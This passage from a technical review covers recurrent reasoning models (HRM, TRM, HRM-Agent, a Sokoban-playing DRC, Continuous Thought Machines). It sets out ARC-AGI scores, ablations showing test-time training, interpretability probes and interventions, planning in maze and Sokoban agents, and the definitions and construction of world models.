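HRM's developers reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize measured 32% on 100 semi-private tasks. The two scores are hard to compare directly because chance can move a score on 100 tasks by several points, and ARC Prize has not matched the two sets for difficulty. ARC Prize treats the 32% as a real result because it would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely overfitted the public tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three tasks out of 120, which ARC Prize does not count as meaningful progress.

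ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. It replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the procedure. Without any tuning, the Transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and with a single segment the two did equally well. HRM uses more computation than a Transformer with the same number of weights, which may explain part of the gap. The division into fast and slow modules, for which HRM is named, therefore adds little to its ARC score.

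Repetition matters much more. Going from one segment to two, which adds a single round of refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

Most of this benefit comes from repetition during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 segments and another with only one, then allowed each a single segment at test time. The first model scored more than 15 points higher. Extra segments at test time added less. Training the network to improve its own trial answers apparently makes its first answer better.

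The altered copies of each task also matter mostly during training. HRM's developers used 1,000 copies per task, but 300 gave nearly the same score, and 30 gave a score within 4 points of the best.

### Why this is test-time training

HRM never receives an ARC task in the form in which a person does. Its training procedure splits each task into separate input-output pairs and gives the task an identifier. At any one time, the network receives one input grid $x$ and a learned vector $e_k$ that stands for task $k$:

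$$\hat{y} = f(x, e_k; \theta)$$

A language model usually gets the example pairs $D_k$ in its prompt, so its answer has the form $\hat{y} = f(x, D_k; \theta)$. In HRM, the example pairs affect the answer only through training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ and the vectors $e_k$ to reduce

$$\sum_k \sum_{(x,y) \in D_k} \mathrm{Loss}\big(f(x, e_k; \theta),\, y\big).$$

In practice, each altered copy of a task has its own identifier. The sum has to include the test tasks, since otherwise their vectors would carry no information. Training excludes the answers to the test inputs, so the model isn't memorising them. But it does adjust its weights on the test tasks' example pairs, which is the definition of test-time training.

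HRM's original training set had 960 tasks: 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 160 tasks from the related benchmark ConceptARC, and the 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. To find out how much HRM learned from other tasks, ARC Prize removed the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and the ConceptARC tasks, and trained only on the example pairs of the evaluation tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%, about three quarters of the original.

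In that experiment, training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could still help with others. A stricter version would train a new network for every task. ARC Prize did not run this version, but expects it to score near the 21% achieved by CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu that works this way. CompressARC starts with only 76,000 random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on each task.

If test-time training accounts for most of the score, other small networks should do about as well with the same approach. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small Transformer, trained from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles with a learned vector for each, scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. These are Vakde's own figures, but they are close to the 45% and 8% that TRM's developer reports for TRM.

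### What happens when TRM gets the wrong identifier

TRM uses task identifiers too. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) used the 400 public evaluation tasks to run three experiments on a trained TRM that ARC Prize had released. They allowed one answer per test input, which differs from the official rules.

The model scored 40% with the correct identifiers and 0% when they were all replaced with either a blank identifier or random ones. The grids, weights and voting procedure stayed the same.

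A score of zero makes sense if the network has learned hundreds of rules and uses the identifier to select among them, because a wrong identifier would make it apply the wrong rule. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier retrieves a stored program, which the small network then carries out, but they did not examine the network's internal states to confirm this.

They also write that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. That seems inconsistent with their own result, since an identifier that played no part in training could not carry information about its task. It also seems inconsistent with ARC Prize's account of HRM, the model TRM builds on. *ARC Prize 2025* describes both models as doing all their important task-specific training at test time.

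TRM scored 29.25% when it ran once on the original test input, and 40% when it ran on 1,000 altered versions of that input and submitted the most frequent answer. Voting therefore accounted for more than a quarter of the final score. ARC Prize, however, found that reducing the number of votes lowered HRM's score only slightly. Both results can be right if a small number of votes produces most of the gain, though the models also differ.

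In the last experiment, Roye-Azar and colleagues decoded an answer after every recursion. The first answer scored 38.25% and the fourth scored 40.5%. Running the model beyond the four recursions used in training did not change the score. All these figures include the 1,000-sample vote, which might compensate for a weak first pass, so they don't show how much recursion helps a single run. They are consistent with ARC Prize's finding that the loop helps mainly during training.

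### Whether the model infers a new rule

ARC-AGI is meant to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Whether HRM and TRM can do this depends on what counts as the system.

The whole procedure, including training, infers new rules, and it solved 32% of the hidden tasks on which ARC Prize ran it. The inference happens during training, when gradient descent fits the example pairs and stores the result in the weights and the identifier's vector. Because training and answering happen in one job, ARC Prize's run took more than nine hours for 100 tasks. When the trained network receives a test input, it applies a rule it has already learned to a grid it has never seen, rather than inferring a new rule. This is generalisation, but only from one grid to another under the same rule.

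A person can attempt a new task after looking at its three example pairs, but HRM has no vector for a task added after training and needs more training first. The claim that HRM "infers the rule when it meets a puzzle" is therefore wrong if it refers to the forward pass.

This limit applies to the published design and may not apply to every recurrent network. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that giving the network the example pairs as input had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that identifiers did better on ARC itself because it has so few tasks. ARC Prize did not check this. The limit doesn't affect Sudoku or mazes, because their rules are the same in training and testing.

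### Sudden solutions and false resting points

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on a single Sudoku drops quickly at first, then plateaus for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it. Averaged over many Sudokus, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment, as one would expect of a model that gradually improves its answer.

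The average error can fall steadily even when each puzzle is solved in a single jump. Suppose ten puzzles start with 20 wrong squares each, and each drops to zero errors in a different segment. The average then falls by two squares per segment.

Ren and Liu plotted how the latent state moves and sorted the runs into four types:

- In a trivial success, the model finds the solution within the first few segments.
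- In a non-trivial success, the state lingers near a wrong answer, then leaps away and reaches the solution.
- In a trivial failure, the state wanders or oscillates without getting anywhere.
- In a non-trivial failure, the state settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer.

False fixed points attract the model's state in the same way as the true one. In one example, Ren and Liu started the model from many places in the latent space. It reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the true fixed point, but stayed trapped for a long time or for good when it started closer to the false one.

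To see why a wrong answer might hold the state, they counted rule violations in the decoded grid:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{count}(d, u) - 1\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $\mathrm{count}(d, u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. If an otherwise correct grid has a 5 where a 3 belongs, the extra 5 causes one violation in its row, one in its column and one in its box, so $\mathcal{E} = 3$. In the example with two fixed points, the false one was at a shallow local minimum of this count. Between there and the solution, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. A process that only ever reduces violations would get stuck there. Ren and Liu consider it premature to say that HRM minimises this count.

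### Failures on nearly finished Sudokus

The same study tested HRM on Sudokus missing only one row or one square. HRM often found the answer in an early segment and then made it wrong in later ones. It kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Sometimes it never produced a correct grid, even with a single square to fill. HRM outputs the whole grid, so it can also change digits that the puzzle supplied.

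HRM's failure to fill in one missing digit is good evidence that it doesn't apply the rules as a person would, since a person who can solve extremely hard Sudokus can also complete a nearly finished one. But the failure came from HRM's training data, which contained only extremely hard puzzles and so didn't teach it to leave a nearly complete grid alone. When Ren and Liu added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the hidden digits revealed, the failures disappeared and accuracy on the hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

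### More attempts, more solutions

If HRM gets trapped because of where it starts, different starting points should help. Ren and Liu found no consistent improvement from adding noise to HRM's latent state, though Sghaier and colleagues later had success with this in TRM. Ren and Liu instead swapped the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, which HRM treats as new puzzles, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten checkpoints from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%.

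Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They argue that the number of attempts should matter less to a solver that reasons. Their data are stronger than this argument. Many search algorithms benefit greatly from restarting at random points, and careful people also catch mistakes by starting over. "Guessing" also suggests luck, but a grid with 50 empty squares can be filled in $9^{50}$ ways, far too many for random tries to find the right one. Chance affects only which fixed point HRM approaches, and getting there takes a great deal of learned computation.

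### Changing the latent state to see what it does

Rodrigues and Kang intervened in HRM's latent states while it was running. On Sudoku, their results support Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of the slow state $z_H$ as the current answer. HRM normally got 81.8% of squares right. Setting $z_H$ to zero for one segment lowered accuracy by 6.8 points at the start of the run and 26 points at the end. Zeroing the fast state $z_L$ for one segment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point at any segment they tested, although zeroing either state throughout the run lowered it by 19.3 points.

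Replacing HRM's $z_H$ partway through a Sudoku with the $z_H$ from a different one shifted its output toward the other puzzle. The output even overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits, and accuracy fell by more than 60 points. Transplanting $z_L$ had almost no effect.

In mazes, the roles of the two states changed. Transplanting $z_L$ from another maze from the fifth segment onward lowered the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while transplanting $z_H$ had little effect until the final segment. The fast state, $z_L$, seems to hold the route in progress, and the slow state, $z_H$, matters most when the model outputs its answer. So the labels "planner" and "worker", which some descriptions of HRM give to the slow and fast modules, do not describe fixed roles.

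Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested whether the slow state does the global planning. They added noise to the latent vector of one square and measured how much of the total change stayed nearby, such as in adjacent squares on a maze route or the same 3-by-3 box in a Sudoku. Noise in the slow state stayed local, although it should spread widely if that state plans globally. In mazes, 37% of the change in HRM remained next to the disturbed square, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. For TRM the share was 58%. In all six combinations of model and task, noise in the slow state stayed at least as local as noise in the fast state. Wider structure builds up only as repeated updates pass these local changes along. The samples were small, with 30 to 50 examples per combination.

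### Information that is present but unused

Another way to study a network is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property from its latent state. Rodrigues and Kang's probes predicted whether a Sudoku square broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether a maze route was valid with 96% accuracy. These results do not by themselves show that HRM checks its answers against the rules.

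They then removed from the latent state the directions the probes relied on. Performance barely changed, and removing random directions had about the same effect. The information is in the state, but HRM does not appear to depend on it in the form the probes read.

Some of the probe scores are also less impressive than they look. A probe that predicted whether a square was correct reached 82.5% accuracy, but HRM gets about 82% of squares right, so a probe that always answered "correct" would do about as well.

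Rodrigues and Kang next tried a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each latent state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. To check whether the one-step gradient was responsible, they retrained HRM with gradients traced through all the updates of a segment. Deleting features from the retrained model lowered the score far more, but the drop was almost the same for the top 50 (29.64 points) as for a random 50 (29.63 points). HRM's computation seems to be spread across the whole state, so nobody has yet isolated a part that applies a particular Sudoku rule.

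### Whether the loop searches, refines or guesses

A search procedure would try a possibility, detect a contradiction and go back to try another. Refinement would improve the current answer a little at each step. A guesser, in Ren and Liu's sense, would settle on the first plausible answer it found.

None of these studies reports evidence that HRM or TRM keeps track of rejected alternatives, though none tested for it directly. A state can drift out of a weak attractor without any record of why the old answer was wrong, so the leaps out of false fixed points need not be backtracking.

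Rodrigues and Kang favour refinement. In their experiments, moving a late $z_H$ to an earlier segment of the same Sudoku improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving an earlier one to a later segment reduced it by 0.2 to 0.6. These small effects are averages over 1,000 puzzles, so they cannot rule out the sudden jumps that Ren and Liu saw in single puzzles. The two studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. In Rodrigues and Kang's data, the states of solved Sudokus settle in a compact region and nearly stop changing, while those of failed ones keep moving. These failures look more like the wandering runs than the ones trapped at a false fixed point.

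For Sudoku, the state is probably best described as settling toward whichever fixed point attracts it, with training having made the right one attractive for a little over half of the hard puzzles. Repetition is essential, since the best single-state recurrent Transformer that Rodrigues and Kang trained solved 51.4% of the grids, about as many as HRM, while the one-pass version solved almost none. The comparison with HRM is rough because they picked the recurrent model's best saved version using the same 500 puzzles, and other versions scored as low as 25.4%. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement*, also dropped the two-module design. Their model receives the puzzle only during an initial stage, then continues updating its latent state alone. They report beating HRM by more than 10% on Sudoku and mazes with up to eight times fewer weights.

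Mazes need far fewer passes through the loop. HRM's trial answer contained a valid route in 24.7% of mazes after the first segment and in 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. On ARC-AGI-1, TRM reaches almost its final score after the first recursion. The same architecture can therefore need many iterations on one benchmark and very few on another, so a result on Sudoku is weak evidence of how the model handles ARC.

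### What a static score leaves untested

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes ARC-AGI-1 and 2 as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". In all four benchmarks, the test ends when the model returns its answer. ARC-AGI allows two attempts, but HRM takes both from the same vote, without feedback on the first.

Two models could both score 100% on Maze-Hard and still behave differently in the maze with a door. One might keep walking into the shut doorway because its route goes through it. The other might wait a few moves, turn back, and take the long way sooner on the next trip. Maze-Hard cannot distinguish them because a model never has to make a second decision. It also cannot measure how many moves a model would waste while learning how the door behaves.

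A low score is equally uninformative about a model's ability to act. A program that follows the left-hand wall would respond to every door it met, but it would fail almost every Maze-Hard map because its route is rarely the shortest.

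## Recurrent reasoners trained to act by reinforcement learning

HRM-Agent is the most direct conversion of a puzzle solver into an agent. Dang and Rawlinson kept HRM's two recurrent modules but replaced the output layer, which filled in the answer grid, with one that rates the possible moves. They trained the network with reward instead of stored solutions, so it never receives a correct route. The main version of the agent also starts each decision from the latent state in which its previous decision ended, rather than from a fresh one.

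### From answers to action values

The new output layer estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for each of four moves. This value is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it makes move $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best moves afterwards. The agent picks the move with the highest value, so it never outputs a route. Any route it works out stays in its latent state.

The training method is Q-learning, which HRM already used for its halting decisions. After every move, the network compares its estimate $Q_\theta(s, a)$ with a target:

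$$y = r + \gamma (1 - d) \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount of 0.95. The value of $d$ is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s, a)$ and $y$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to a second copy of the network that slowly follows the first, which keeps the targets from shifting at every adjustment.

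Unlike the next state in HRM's halting rule, $s'$ comes from outside the network and includes whatever the doors did in the meantime.

Suppose the agent is three moves from the goal and no door interferes. A correct step earns no immediate reward but leads to a square two moves from the goal, which is worth 0.95, so the target is $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$. Walking into a wall gives a reward of $-0.01$ and leaves the agent where it was, so the target is $-0.01 + 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$. Most of the difference comes from the wasted move. Only the final move earns the reward of 1, and the targets gradually pass its value back to earlier moves during training.

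This is much poorer feedback than HRM gets from a marked map. The agent has to explore to find the goal at all. All of its moves are random at the start of training, and 15% still are at the end. In tests it always takes the move it rates highest.

The network has 541,186 parameters, about 2% of HRM's 27 million, and receives a map of 121 squares instead of the 900 in Maze-Hard. Dang and Rawlinson chose small mazes to test first whether HRM could learn from reward at all.

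### Two mazes with doors

The first maze has four rooms connected by four doorways. One door is always closed, and at every environment step there is a 5% chance that the maze reassigns the closed door at random. The chance that a ten-step plan meets no reassignment is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The closed door therefore changes at least once during about four in ten plans, though many of these changes do no harm because the newly closed door is not on the route. If the closed door blocks the way, the next change is 20 steps away on average, so going round is usually better than waiting. There is always a way round because only one door is closed at a time.

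The walls of the four rooms never move, so a network could in principle memorise the best move for every position. Memorising is much harder in the second maze, with its five independently switching doors, because the doors and ten extra walls take new positions in every episode. A path-finding program checks that a route to the goal exists when all the doors are open, but closed doors can temporarily block every route, and the agent then has to wait.

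After training, HRM-Agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes in both mazes. Dang and Rawlinson argue that an agent can score above 87.5% in the four-rooms maze only if it can go through three doorways in a row. Roughly half of all trips are between neighbouring rooms, and the door between them is closed in a quarter of those, so the agent must take the long way round in 12.5% of trips.

The argument leaves out the possibility of waiting at a closed door. An episode can last 80 steps, and the chance that a closed door goes 60 steps without a reassignment is below 5%, so an agent that simply stood there would usually get through too. Episode length is better evidence of good navigation. In both mazes, episodes averaged close to ten steps, which Dang and Rawlinson give as the approximate theoretical optimum.

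### Carried against reset state

To find out what the carried state contributes, Dang and Rawlinson trained a second version that starts every environment step from the same random vector. This version also reached about 99%. In the maze with random walls, they trained each version five times, and in four of the five runs the version with carried state reached high success and short routes sooner. This suggests that carried state speeds up learning, but the evidence is weak. If each version were equally likely to learn faster in each comparison, a result at least this favourable to carried state would occur nearly one time in five.

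The reset version succeeds because every observation in these mazes shows the whole map, including all the doors. An agent that starts blank therefore loses only its earlier work, which it can redo. If the agent could see a door only from nearby, the reset version would lose track of a closed door as soon as it turned away. Dang and Rawlinson name such partially observable mazes as a next step.

The training method may also limit what the carried state can do. No gradient passes from one environment step back to the previous one, just as none passes between segments in HRM. The network can learn to use the state it receives, but no gradient trains it to store information for later steps.

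Carrying state forward can even do harm, because an agent that settles too quickly on its previous plan may stop considering others, especially early in training. Dang and Rawlinson suggest carrying state forward only some of the time if this becomes a problem on harder tasks.

They also switched off the halting mechanism to make the latent state easier to analyse, so the agent cannot run extra updates for a difficult decision. Its weights stay fixed during tests, and the doors switch as often in testing as in training, so the mazes don't test whether the agent could adapt to doors that behave differently. They compared HRM-Agent only with another version of itself, so it is unknown whether an ordinary recurrent network would have done as well.

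### How far the latent state moves at each step

Dang and Rawlinson suspected that the latent state contains part or all of the route to the goal. To test this, they measured the distance between the state after each internal update and the final state of the same environment step. After the first update, the carried state was much closer to its final state than the reset state was. The distance was larger if a door had just changed. In the maze with random walls, the carried state also settled faster, whether or not a door had changed.

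These results are consistent with the agent storing a route and revising it when the maze changes, but there is a simpler explanation. Between steps, the agent moves one square and perhaps a door switches. If similar maps lead to similar final states, the last final state will be a better starting point than a random vector, whatever the state represents. A network that stored only the values of the four moves could produce similar curves.

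The measurements also mix door changes that block the agent's route with changes elsewhere in the maze. A sharper test would separate them, since only a blocked route requires a new plan. An even better test would read a route out of the latent state, change it there, and check whether the agent follows the changed route. Nobody has reported this for HRM-Agent, but two research groups have done it with an older kind of recurrent agent.

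### Agents that play Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game and found that it solved more levels when it could compute for a few steps before its first move. They concluded that the network plans internally but did not define this precisely, according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

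The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has much in common with HRM-Agent. It keeps a vector for every square of the map, updates its latent state several times before each move, and carries this state over to the next environment step. The most studied version has three layers and makes three passes through them per move. Researchers call each pass an internal tick.

The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The training is model-free, meaning the network has no separate component for predicting what the game will do next.

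Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for a plan in this latent state. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The label was "never" if no such move followed. Because these labels depend on the agent's later moves, the probes could succeed only if the latent state contained information about those moves.

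The probes succeeded, and did far better than probes that read the map directly. Each probe read only the 32 numbers for its own square, and adding the surrounding squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn on the map, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

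### Changing the plan inside the network

As the probes of HRM showed, a latent state can contain information that the network doesn't depend on. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the Sokoban agent's latent state during play. A probe for a class such as "left" or "never" has a vector $w_k$, and adding it to the latent vector of a square pushes the network toward representing that class there:

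$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The intervention added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

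| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked too, perhaps because a strong disturbance on the short route can drive the agent away from it, but their success varied widely between sets. The trained vectors did better in every layer, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour, so these representations help determine what the agent does.

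Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test on difficult standard levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they raised a probe's score for the desired direction to a chosen level $\alpha$ and changed the latent state as little as possible:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the latent state at a square and $p$ is the probe's vector for that direction. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual movement as intended in 49% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

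Bush and colleagues changed the agent's own route successfully in over 90% of their levels, but Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in only 7% of cases on difficult levels. The tests differ enough to explain much of this gap. Bush and colleagues changed several squares, maintained most of the changes throughout the level, and made sure that both routes led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one square at a time, so the rest of the latent state still contained the old plan. On hard levels, the agent's route probably also depends on where it must stand to push the next box, which would make the box plan more important than the route plan.

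They also found that once the interference stops, the agent usually makes a better plan and follows it. The agent therefore keeps working on the plan in its latent state while it plays.

### What extra thinking steps buy

Both groups gave the agent extra time at the start of a level by adding thinking steps, in which it receives the same observation repeatedly and its moves have no effect. Bush and colleagues used five such steps, which add 15 internal ticks, and found that the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting the agent's later actions.

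This is stronger evidence for the use of carried state than anything in the HRM-Agent experiments. The Sokoban agent's plan can improve while its observation stays the same only because each step builds on the state left by the previous one. If each step started from a fixed state, the same observation would produce the same plan every time. Dang and Rawlinson could have run a similar test by holding HRM-Agent still in an unchanging maze, but they did not report one.

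Taufeeque and colleagues found that thinking steps had a modest effect on play. Six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and more than 16 lowered it slightly. The gains were largest on levels with long solutions. When the agent went without thinking steps on levels that it needed them to solve, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution. Thinking steps seem to help mainly by giving the agent time to plan beyond the first box before it makes an irreversible move.

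Bush and colleagues examined saved versions of the network from early in training. The better their probes could read a plan from a version, the more additional levels that version solved when given thinking steps. This correlation can't prove that the plan causes the benefit, but together with the interventions it is good evidence that it does.

The agent can also get extra time without help from the experimenters. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step costs points. Walking one square away and back costs 0.2 points and gives the network six more ticks, which is cheap if it saves a level worth 10. Several results support this explanation:

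- Most loops began within the first five steps of a level.
- Plans were worse than usual at the start of a loop, and they improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable other times.
- Six forced thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops.
- When the experimenters replaced a loop with thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

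The agent uses up time in the environment to gain time for internal computation. This works in Sokoban because nothing moves unless the player does. In Dang and Rawlinson's mazes, the doors could switch during the loop and make the improved plan outdated.

### Whether the Sokoban agent searches

Bush and colleagues followed the decoded plans from tick to tick and found that the paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. They liken this to a parallel bidirectional search. In some examples, the agent first planned a direct but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one.

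Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as generating several plans, estimating how good each is and choosing the best. They found some signs that the network considers more than one plan, but none that it holds competing plans at the same time or represents a plan's value. The number of thinking steps a level needed was also unrelated to the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, did on it. They have low confidence in this negative result, because the network could be searching in a way their probes don't detect.

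Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later explained part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that particular channels of the latent state each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will get pushed that way. The learned connections between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend the plan square by square from both ends. Negative values mark obstacles. So the network has learned part of a model of the game even though its training is model-free. This account supports the bidirectional growth that Bush and colleagues observed, but it does not require the network to choose from a list of complete plans.

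Both groups also found evidence of plans in a ResNet, so a plan of this kind doesn't require a repeated loop. A ResNet passes each observation through its layers once and carries no state between moves, so it has to work out its plan again at every step.

Sokoban is also fully observable and entirely predictable, so a perfect one-shot solver could list every move in advance. An agent therefore rarely has a reason to change its plan, except to correct its own mistakes. Bush and colleagues do show a few levels in which walls appear or disappear during play, which never happened in training, and the agent adapts its plan. But these examples were selected, so we can't tell from them how often the agent would cope with such a change.

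### Other recurrent models in environments

*Tiny Recursive Control* (2025) adapts TRM to control problems, where the output is a series of continuous quantities such as forces. TRM improves its answer using only its own layers, while this model improves a planned sequence of controls by simulating its physical effects. Like TRM, it uses one network for two latent states, one for the overall strategy and one for immediate corrections. The simulation provides feedback that TRM lacks, but only about a predicted trajectory, so the model needs a new observation to detect when the real system behaves differently from the simulated one.

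Partial observability enters with the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a recurrent network that Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, tested on images and puzzles as well as in environments. Each of its neurons has a small network of its own that reads the last $M$ signals the neuron received and computes its next activity $z$. For its outputs, the CTM uses a measure of how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together:

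$$S_{ij}^t \propto \sum_{\tau \le t} e^{-r_{ij}(t - \tau)} z_i^\tau z_j^\tau$$

The learned rate $r_{ij}$ determines how quickly older activity stops counting for neurons $i$ and $j$.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) points out that a CTM starts every run from the same learned state when it classifies images. In an environment, it starts from a learned state only at the beginning of an episode, and its neural activity carries over from one environment step to the next. Darlow and colleagues trained the CTM with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which directly adjusts the policy to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected.

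Darlow and colleagues hid part of the state in all three test environments. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings up an arm with two joints. Observations in both normally include speeds, but they removed them. A single CartPole observation then gives the pole's angle but not which way it is falling, so the agent has to compare it with earlier observations. In the third environment, another four-room maze, the agent sees only the seven-by-seven area in front of it.

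The CTM performed about as well in all three as an LSTM of equal size. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, also carries a latent state, and the DRC's layers are a variant of it. The results support what Darlow and colleagues wanted to show, that a CTM can learn from continuous interaction. They did not aim to beat the LSTM. Unlike Dang and Rawlinson, they did not train a comparison version with reset state. But the observations leave out information that the agent needs, so good performance here is better evidence that the agent uses the past.

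In these environments, each neuron in the CTM has a short memory window, covering five environment steps in Acrobot and ten in the other two. On other tasks, the CTM computes the sum for $S_{ij}$ over its whole history, but here it sums only over this window because an episode can run to thousands of ticks. It can retain older information only through the neurons' ongoing activity.

Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Memory Machines*, found that this design can be limiting even with the longer sum. They had the CTM reproduce a sequence of 100 vectors of random numbers between −1 and 1. Its mean squared error was 0.31, barely better than the 0.33 a model would get by always answering zero. On a different test, Darlow and colleagues had found that a CTM could recall, with over 96% accuracy, handwritten digits that had already left its window, but it had to remember at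 most four of them.

Regan and colleagues added a long-term memory that the network can read and rewrite at every update, which brought the copying error below 0.05. On 39-by-39 mazes given as complete images, the share solved rose from 37% to 62%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because results varied widely between the three training runs. The memory seems to have contributed little to the maze result, because the network hardly read from it there. That makes sense, since the whole map stays available. An agent that has to remember a closed door it can no longer see would need such a memory more, but the main experiments include no environment of that kind.

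## How world models are built, revised and tested

A world model predicts what the environment will do next. It takes the agent's history $h_t$ (everything it has observed and done so far) and a possible action $a_t$, and gives a probability for each next observation and reward:

$$\hat{p}(o_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The history matters under partial observability, because a door the agent passed five moves ago may still be on its route.

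A world model predicts what would follow from any action, including ones the policy never picks. HRM-Agent's action values predict only total future reward, so a value of 0.90 for a move doesn't indicate whether the door will be open.

Researchers use the term "world model" in several other ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, and notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Some researchers also apply the term to a network that only represents the current state. By the definition above, a latent state that encodes the position of every door is not a world model, because it contains no prediction of what the doors will do.

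### A simulator, an implicit model or a program

A learned simulator is a neural network, trained on recorded transitions, that lets an agent try out actions before taking them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (Rodionov, 2026) gives several examples. Dyna, an early design, combined learning from real steps with planning on simulated ones. Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a controller can train inside a compressed model of its environment. MuZero predicts only the rewards, values and policies it needs for planning, without reconstructing the full observation.

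In an implicit world model, such as the Sokoban agent's, knowledge of what actions do is spread through the network's weights and latent state rather than held in a separate simulator. Researchers can detect such a model only by probing the network or studying its behaviour.

A world model can also be a program, usually in Python, that a language model writes while it explores. Rodionov cites WorldCoder, which builds such a program from interaction and rewrites it when it conflicts with the agent's observations. People can read and edit the program, and revising it requires no change to the language model's weights. But maintaining it takes time and computation, and planning with an inaccurate program can lead the agent to choose bad actions.

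### One cycle in the maze with a door

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around a cycle of predicting, acting, comparing and revising. The language model writes a program $P$ of this form:

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation, and $z_t$ is whatever the program remembers, such as a count of moves.

Suppose the door in the small maze runs on a timer and switches every four moves, but the agent doesn't know this. Its first program assumes that the door never moves. The cycle could then go as follows:

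1. **Predict.** The door is open at the start, so the program predicts that the ten-move route will work.
2. **Act and compare.** The first three observations match the predictions. After the fourth move, the door is shut, so the harness cancels the other six moves and reports the mismatch.
3. **Revise.** The door might have shut for good, it might shut whenever the walker reaches the fourth square, or it might run on a timer. The harness replays the recorded moves through each new program and reports any step that the program gets wrong. All three ideas pass.
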